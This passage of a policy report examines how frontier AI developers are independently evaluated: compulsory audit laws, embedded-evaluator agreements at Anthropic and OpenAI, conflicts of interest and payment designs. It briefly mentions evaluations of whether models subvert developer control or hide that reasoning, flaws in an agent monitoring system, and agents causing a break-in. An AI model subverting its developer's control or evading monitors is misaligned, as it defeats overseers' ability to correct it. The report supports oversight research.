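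Weil acknowledges that insurance works badly for catastrophic losses. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The expected annual loss is $1 billion for society but only $10 million for the insurer. A premium based on the insurer's expected loss would reflect 1% of the danger, and the insurer would have little reason to investigate the rest.

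Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do. Five developers contributing $10 billion each would cover only 5% of the loss in this example. He also proposes punitive damages after near misses and government backing for very large claims. The punitive damages are more promising because a company can still pay them when the catastrophe hasn't happened.

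He also argues that the precautions insurers would demand against ordinary losses, such as better containment of agents, reduce catastrophic risk too. This is plausible for the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in but less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer worried mainly about hacking claims might never ask for the relevant tests.

Weil would keep targeted public oversight for the risks that premiums don't capture. His objection to IVOs therefore also applies to his alternative, because the government would need its own experts for the most extreme risks, which the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are meant to address.

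### How the laws compare with a well-designed system

Kalkar and colleagues describe the institutions they think IVOs need. Before testing, an evaluator would file a plan listing the evidence it requires. An oversight body would check that these requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator could issue a binding ruling if the company objected. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. The table compares each law with the main conditions.

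| Condition | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can get the evidence it needs | Yes, though the developer may dispute what the power covers | Documents only, with no separate penalty for withholding them | No right of access to a developer that declines | Yes, with daily fines, but no arbitrator |
| The company pays without choosing the evaluator | The company doesn't choose, but the public pays | No | No | No |
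| Someone other than the company decides who is qualified | Yes, the Commission | No | Yes, a state agency | Yes, the Under Secretary |
| The authorities can see the full findings | Yes | No, they may get a redacted copy | No such duty on developers | Yes |
| The public learns what the evaluator couldn't examine | No duty to publish | Partly, through a description of the methods and materials | No such duty on developers | Yes, unless that part is redacted |

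Of all the conditions, the common fund would make the biggest difference, but none of the laws includes it. It would also address Weil's complaint about leniency, because IVOs would compete for the approval of an administrator instead of a developer. However, the administrator could come under political pressure, and a favourite evaluator might get most of the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, and rotation among qualified IVOs.

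They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to decide, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The FRONTIER Act requires the IVO to describe any serious limits on its access, but it doesn't specify what happens if those limits prevent a conclusion. The Under Secretary's regulations could treat an inconclusive report as a failure to show adequate protection.

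Kalkar and colleagues criticise most of these American measures for concentrating on frontier developers and catastrophes. They propose that evaluators examine a particular use of a model, since the same model might need independent checks when it screens job applicants but none when it drafts emails. This matters more to an agency buying an AI system for public services than to a government worried about an unreleased model's ability to design a weapon, because nobody has put that model to a particular use yet.

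Several of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet, and building them would take years. The authors belong to organisations that promote or carry out evaluations and might benefit from a compulsory fund. They also want the oversight body to do no evaluations itself, to avoid conflicts of interest. This may make supervision harder, because officials who never test a model will struggle to recognise a poor test. A government could keep a separate public testing team, such as CAISI or the UK institute, and have it repeat a sample of the IVOs' work.

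## Agreeing access and publication terms inside a developer

While legislators debated compulsory audits, developers began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. In these embedded evaluations, outsiders have access to some of the developer's internal systems and staff. They can examine training runs, the company's own safety tests and records of what its models did during internal use, none of which they could see by testing a model from outside. But the developer grants this access voluntarily, and the agreement the evaluators sign determines how much they see and how much they can tell the public.

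### What the developers promised, and what they asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised a similar programme on 12 September, with "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

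Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, only its standard right to redact confidential information. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the terms the companies later announced don't show whose account of early October was right.

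Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models.

OpenAI had already given outsiders access twice that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

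| Agreement | People and time | What they can see | Contact with staff | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | One researcher from each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and under escort | Some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report; no right to disclose redactions |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, six days over three visits | Internal records of the incident | A technical contact at OpenAI | A report with OpenAI's redactions |
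| Anthropic with METR, October | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Findings without a veto; redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic with SecureBio | A review of one chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's access | Unclear | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI with Apollo, November | Six people, four months | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
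| OpenAI with METR, November | Unclear | Samples from one large training run | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| OpenAI with Transluce, November | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Pre-approved staff | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire, November | Unclear | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

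CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of agreement between Anthropic and its evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

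SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The tiers seem to measure how well Anthropic knows an evaluator. They evidently don't measure competence, since two governments have bought biological tests from SecureBio. Limiting a new evaluator's access and publication rights at first is reasonable, but Anthropic has promised only to consider expanding SecureBio's after the review. A public body that copies the tiers should write down what an evaluator has to do to move up.

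### Scope and method

The scope clause sets what an evaluator may investigate. In a weak version, the developer picks the claims, models and dates, and the evaluator has to ignore anything interesting outside them. Apollo's terms are fairly close to this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

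Strong access terms set a broad question and let the evaluator follow leads. This freedom mattered in the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI planned as a two-day visit but extended to six days by inviting the researchers back.

A narrow scope lets six people investigate four claims properly in four months, and lets readers check whether the report covers all four. But the developer may choose the model or training run that it expects to look best. METR's new agreement with OpenAI reduces this risk by covering the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI can't easily manipulate a criterion based on size. A public body could similarly ask for "the most capable model in internal use on the day of signing", and reserve a fifth of the evaluator's time for unexpected leads.

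A separate clause sets out how much control the evaluator has over its methods. An evaluator with the least control reruns the developer's tests with the developer's tools, while one with the most designs its own tests, uses its own software and changes course without asking the developer. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and revise its experiments as it goes. Transluce will mainly review OpenAI's internal tests, but can also run some of its own.

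Goodfire, by contrast, will monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a public body shouldn't count it as an independent check.

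### Systems and data

A weak access clause lists a few models and documents and lets the developer decide on any further requests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes such a clause, which Transluce accepted. Transluce gets access to at least one internal-only model, the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's written arguments for why its systems are safe. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. However, Transluce secured the right to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

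A strong clause gives the evaluator access to the same systems as the developer's own risk-assessment team, with a short list of exceptions. METR has this access at Anthropic, along with company laptops and office space. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The architecture exception could matter because some designs would let a model reason in a form that people can't read.

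The two clauses differ by more than the items they list. An evaluator that has to request each document must already know it exists, while one that can search may come across a worrying email thread by accident. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps in the data that less experienced evaluators might have missed.

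Security rules can also limit what evaluators learn. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. OpenAI has good reason to protect its code, but an escort learns which files interest the evaluators. Logs that only the security team can open would offer similar protection without revealing to the teams under review what the evaluators are looking for.

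### Conversations with staff

Employees can tell evaluators which documents to ask for and which tests staff distrust. A strong clause lets evaluators interview anyone in private, lets any employee approach them, and forbids the developer from punishing either side for doing so, while a weak one limits evaluators to contacts the developer has chosen.

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee would therefore need to bring a serious complaint to Apollo with OpenAI's knowledge.

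Apollo also can't publish anything it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could check the logs if they are within its scope. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI against careless or mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company keep a true remark out of the report if Apollo can't establish it independently.

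Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement helps, but it doesn't protect an employee who later gets into trouble for sharing too much.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much this protection could matter. Around the first week of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his written account that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside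 safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three warned that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The letter had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

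Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, employees elsewhere in the company will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An agreement can reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what staff may share and by requiring the developer to tell the evaluator if it disciplines anyone over their contact with the evaluator.

### Redaction and approval

The weakest redaction terms for an evaluator let the developer remove any non-public information and bar the evaluator from revealing that anything was removed. METR and Redwood accepted these terms for the monitoring pilot, though they said they expected more openness in future. Readers of their summary therefore couldn't know whether OpenAI had removed anything.

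Strong publication terms limit redactions to defined categories, give the developer a deadline, and let the evaluator say publicly what kind of evidence is missing and whether it agrees with the redactions. In October, Anthropic described METR's terms in much this way. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are weaker because OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI can't remove evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

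The best evidence of how such terms work in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, although the categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but a public body should still ask for the contract rather than rely on an announcement.

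Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is difficult because the best evidence of how a company speeds up its research is also what its rivals would most like to know. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice between them.

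An approval clause goes further than redaction because it lets the developer block the whole report. Anthropic requires one for evaluators in its lowest tier. It says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, which would justify a right to comment but hardly a veto. METR and Transluce don't face a general veto, but OpenAI has barred Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. That restriction is important because the accidents of 2026 included attacks by agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI's board safety committee will get Transluce's complete findings. A stronger clause would also let Transluce publish its results on an internal-only model once the model is released, or after a fixed period if it never is.

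Even an evaluator with full control of its text may hold back. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A contract clause cannot remove this pressure while the developer is free to choose another evaluator next time or not to invite one at all.

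### Other clients, duration and exit

Developers want evaluators to keep one client's secrets from another. According to Reuters, ideas discussed in October included having employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

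A clause that restricts evaluators from working with a developer's competitors is better if it binds only the individuals who saw the developer's secrets, for a stated number of months. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If such clauses bound whole organisations, every evaluator would have to choose one developer, and none could compare the two. The narrower clause is still expensive, because an evaluator that needs six people at each of two companies must employ twelve instead of using the same six at both. The clause should also allow the evaluator to use general lessons, such as a new way to catch a model cheating, with its other clients.

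Short agreements make it hard to study how a model changes. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, so part of its time will fall over Christmas. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final. Apollo has four months, which is long enough to follow a model through several stages of training. A strong clause would tie the access period to stages of the model's development, for example from the start of a training run until a month after release, so that delays by the developer don't use up the evaluator's time.

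The agreement should also cover how fixes are checked after the report. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every problem from the monitoring pilot that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this when they published their summary ten weeks after the pilot ended. A return visit of a few days would let the evaluator test the fixes before anyone relies on them.

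Exit clauses, which set out what happens if an evaluation ends early, get little attention. Even the published terms of Transluce's pilot, which are unusually detailed, don't cover OpenAI ending the pilot early. Under a weak clause, the developer can cancel the evaluators' badges and keep everything they have collected, which is a practical danger if all their notes are on the developer's laptops. A strong clause requires notice and lets the evaluator report on the evidence gathered so far and say who ended the work. The parties can also have a neutral third party keep an encrypted copy of the notes.

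### How the terms measure up

Critics argued that OpenAI's November programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The article also cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

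OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. She added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but he doesn't think it meets Altman's pledge. The critics are right about the wording on access, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

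OpenAI's claim that there are no standards is less convincing. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, set out five conditions. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October. The conditions aren't neutral, since the signatories include people who run or work for Transluce, METR, FAR.AI and SecureBio, but they are specific enough to test the agreements against.

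| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI, November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their reports | METR largely meets it; SecureBio needs approval to publish | Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment; Goodfire's independence is doubtful |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree | Partly: several evaluators, but only one with deep access | Partly: four evaluators, with little overlap between their questions |
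| Open methods, findings and terms, with limited redaction | Partly: METR disclosed the redactions but lost most of its key evidence | Partly: Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Protection against retaliation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Nearly, except for model architecture and legal advice | No |

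Anthropic does worse on independence if its ties to Accenture count. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators with other significant commercial business with the developer, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for the work.

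The Forum would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, so its conditions might have permitted much of what Anthropic cut from METR's November report. This is a gap in the letter, which limits the reasons for a redaction but not how much of the evidence a developer can remove.

In its own proposals, published on 14 October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. As written, METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting these proposals, but Apollo's terms do not meet the one on private interviews.

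The evaluators know these terms fall short. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the Forum's letter in September, and in November Transluce accepted an agreement that meets neither the access nor the publication condition in that letter. Transluce called the pilot a first step. A public body that has legal powers or buys the developer's products may be able to insist on better terms.

### What a public body can copy

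A government can use the best clauses from several of these agreements, and can add some that a nonprofit has no power to demand.

1. Copy Anthropic's benchmark for access: whatever the developer's own risk-assessment team can see. A list of systems goes out of date when the company adopts a new tool, while a benchmark doesn't. The agreement should then list the exceptions.

2. Copy Transluce's record of requests. The evaluator publishes what it asked for, what it received and what difference each refusal made. This costs almost nothing, and a developer that expects to see its refusals in print has a reason to refuse less.

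3. Copy OpenAI's promise to Apollo that it won't withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. On its own, the promise is hard to enforce, because the company can usually find another reason. The developer should give a written reason for each refusal or redaction to someone who can see the material.

4. Extend Transluce's arrangement for the full report. Transluce sends it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an agreement with a government should send it to the government as well. METR's report on Anthropic would have been much more useful to officials who could read the missing evidence. Developers will worry about freedom-of-information requests, so the public body should find out beforehand which exemptions apply. If none does, its staff could read the report on the developer's premises.

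5. Replace the developer's process for settling disputes. Transluce has to take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. All of these belong to OpenAI or the foundation behind it. A public body could name an outside arbitrator with security clearance and give them ten days to rule. If the arbitrator misses the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions without the disputed evidence.

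6. Put an expiry date on redactions. Trade secrets age quickly in this field, so a redaction could lapse after a year unless the developer shows that the information is still sensitive.

7. Protect the people who talk. The agreement should let staff speak to evaluators in private and forbid retaliation for doing so in good faith. It should also give them a written guide to what they may share, so that neither they nor their employer has to guess.

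Unlike METR, a public body may be able to fine or sue the company it is visiting. If anything an engineer says can become evidence in an enforcement case, the developer's lawyers will want to attend every conversation. But a regulator that promised never to act on the evaluators' findings would have little reason to visit. One compromise is to keep notes of voluntary interviews out of enforcement cases but let the government use test results and demand documents through its ordinary legal powers.

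## Paying evaluators without buying the finding

An evaluator can favour a developer without writing anything false. It decides how long to keep trying to bring out a dangerous ability, how to grade odd results and how strongly to word its conclusions. METR published all three of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the lowest and truthfully said it came from the usual method. Good terms on access and publication don't prevent this, so a public buyer also has to ask what the evaluator stands to gain or lose from its findings.

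### Conflicts of interest, with and without a fee

An evaluator's most obvious conflict of interest is the hope of being hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" A fixed fee paid in advance doesn't help much, because the auditor is worrying about the next contract.

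Refusing the fee removes this conflict but leaves several others. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. METR would otherwise have to pay for this use, some of which supports work other than testing the donor's models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR wrote that free computing and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". For an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models, losing access may be worse than losing a fee, because it can look for another donor but only a model's developer can provide access before release.

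Friendships and career hopes can also create conflicts of interest, however the evaluator is paid. METR said in the same report that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A buyer can still keep testers from evaluating a company where they have applied for a job or where their spouse works.

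An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more than the evaluation fee. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is evaluating Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic, while Accenture also helps other businesses adopt those models. When the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, its AI model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to clients why they had recommended it. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation acknowledged this conflict.

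Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and some 9,000 clients, so losing the evaluation work would barely affect it, whereas a small nonprofit might have to dismiss staff. Accenture's size therefore gives it some independence from a developer it evaluates, but less when that developer also supports a large and growing part of its consulting practice.

Interests can also push an evaluator towards alarm. Donors who give because AI seems dangerous may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding nothing, and frightening results get more press coverage than dull ones. Still, evaluators concerned about AI risk do publish reassuring results. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and called this "really good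 news". These examples don't rule out donor influence, but an evaluator that only wanted to alarm people would not have said these things.

A donor may also have ties to a developer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true, since an investor in Anthropic is neither the company nor an executive. A buyer should ask who the large donors are and what they own.

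| Interest | Likely effect on findings | Does it remain without a fee? | What a public buyer can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of being hired again | Milder | Only as a wish to be invited back | The share of income that comes from each developer |
| Fear of losing access or free computing | Milder | Yes | Access terms that outlast a bad report; computing at the buyer's expense |
| Other sales to the developer | Milder | Yes | Disclosure of all business within the group, and exclusion if it is large |
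| Friendships and hopes of a job | Milder | Yes | Declarations by named staff, and a waiting period before they join the developer |
| A funder's wish for alarming results | Harsher | Yes, and donations may make it stronger | A test plan and thresholds fixed in advance, and publication of tests that found nothing |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment affects findings comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers choose and pay their evaluators.

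The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which made four changes:

- The scheme assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- A separate technical team returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
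- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they wanted each factory to pass with believable readings.

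Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives caused the difference. Factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

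The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less than the full effect.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest measure to apply to AI evaluations. It requires a fund, a fee schedule and a way to invoice developers, and it works as well for five developers as for 473 factories. The fee also has to be high enough to cover thorough work. Otherwise, central payment would remove the developer's influence but give evaluators a new reason to cut corners.

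Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. A pollution auditor with the right equipment could visit almost any factory, but a team that tests models for biological risk can't take over a cyber evaluation. Suppose there are three qualified biology evaluators and a developer releases a model every two months. Each evaluator would be assigned to that developer about twice a year, so it would still want to stay on good terms with the developer, even though the developer could no longer reward it with the next assignment.

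The developer could reward the evaluator in other ways, with longer access, free tokens, consulting work or jobs for its staff, so central payment has to come with rules against these benefits. Random assignment also fails if the developer can turn away whoever is drawn. In Gujarat the audits were compulsory, but an AI developer under a voluntary agreement could object to one evaluator after another on security grounds until it got the one it wanted. A public buyer could allow one objection per evaluation, with written reasons, and then assign the next name.

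Back-checks carry over well to some tests and badly to others. Smoke has a concentration that a second team can measure with the same instrument. A second team can also rerun 200 specified tests on the same version of a model. If two teams search for dangerous behaviour that nobody has listed and only one finds some, the other may have been careless or unlucky. The second team can at least examine the first team's logs. (What this costs, and how often to do it, is a separate matter.)

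The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to AI. Honest reports changed what factories did in Gujarat because the state had numerical limits and a regulator that could shut a factory down. An honest AI evaluation might change nothing if the developer faces no penalty and publishes the report when few people will notice.

A government could test whether being paid by developers biases evaluators by randomising who pays for each evaluation. Randomising by developer would reveal little with only five developers. Five developers each releasing a model every two months would produce about 30 releases a year, and testing each release for three kinds of risk would give 90 evaluations. The government could randomly choose some of these for evaluators it pays and assigns, leave the rest to evaluators the developers hire, and have a third team recheck a sample from both groups. If the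 same evaluator made more mistakes in the developer's favour when the developer was paying, that would be good evidence of bias. The experiment would take a few years and require the developers' consent or a law, but it would be far more informative than the current arguments about who is independent.

### Rewarding catches or penalising misses

A government could also try to design the payment so that careful evaluators earn more. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this for a market of private regulators, which correspond roughly to IVOs.

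In their model, each IVO first decides whether to be careful. Careful work costs 1 unit and, in the main example, gives the IVO a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A careless IVO avoids this cost but catches no unsafe companies. AI companies then observe this choice and decide whether to develop their systems safely. Safe development is slower, so a company that skips it is more likely to win the race to market, unless a disaster happens or an IVO catches the company and forces it to slow down. Over time, companies and IVOs copy whatever has worked for others.

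The government can't see which IVOs are careful, so a flat payment to all of them gives them no added reason to be careful. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. A "bounty" pays an IVO only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every IVO, but the government takes the money back if the IVO misses an unsafe company. The table applies the paper's formulas to its example, with a payment of 1.2 units.

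| What companies do | Bounty, careful IVO | Bounty, careless IVO | Vigilant, careful IVO | Vigilant, careless IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the IVO is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. When companies see that an IVO is careful, they act safely, so the IVO catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then becomes careless, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, a careful IVO keeps its payment because the companies acted safely, while a careless one loses it. An IVO therefore earns more by being careful whenever the payment is larger than the extra cost of careful work.

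The example makes bounties look slightly worse than necessary because it sets the bounty too low. A 60% chance of a 1.2-unit bounty is worth 0.72 units, which wouldn't cover the cost of careful work even if every company were unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 units would cover it in that case but still wouldn't help in the last row, so the main argument holds.

Vigilant incentives aren't perfect in the model either. If companies come to act safely whatever the IVO does, a careless IVO earns more than a careful one. IVOs then become less careful, and unsafe companies eventually return. If the payment is too generous, IVOs keep investing even where the risk is low, and they slow down companies that society would prefer to move faster.

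Two assumptions matter a great deal in practice. The first is that the government always finds out when an IVO has missed something. If it finds out only a fraction *q* of the time, a careless IVO keeps its payment with probability 1 − *q*, so the payment has to exceed the extra cost of careful work divided by *q*. If careful work costs an extra £100,000 and the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the IVO must have more than £400,000 at stake, which could be more than its whole fee. Bova and colleagues say that governments would need their own knowledge of advanced AI and the ability to monitor companies independently.

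The second is that IVOs never raise a false alarm. A real evaluator that loses money only for missing dangers can protect itself by calling everything dangerous. Gujarat avoided this by paying for accuracy, so a reading that was too high counted as an error, as did one that was too low. Buyers of AI evaluations should do the same where there is a result to check, and treat an unsupported warning as an error.

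Competition in the model also differs from the real market. The calculations use 50 IVOs and 50 companies that learn by imitation, whereas there are only a handful of leading developers, and they can plan ahead. Bova and colleagues accept that large companies may be less likely to learn by copying their peers. The result is a good reason to distrust bounties, but it doesn't show how much a government should pay.

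Bova and colleagues also warn against indirect bounties. An evaluator that gets its next grant or contract because it became famous for catching a dangerous model has much the same incentive as one paid directly for the finding. It might exaggerate, or lose interest in the routine work that deters bad behaviour. Donors and public buyers can avoid encouraging this by judging evaluators on whether later evidence confirmed their reports.

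### A simulation of an evaluator that sells to developers

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator becomes a business with developers as customers. The simulated market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of users. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. The evaluator publishes scores, and developers, funders and users react to them.

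In the version with a commercial evaluator, developers can pay to enter a test several times and have their best score count. They can also pay for early access to new tests, which helps them predict how the evaluator will weight different skills. Some developers receive extra money from a parent company to spend on entries.

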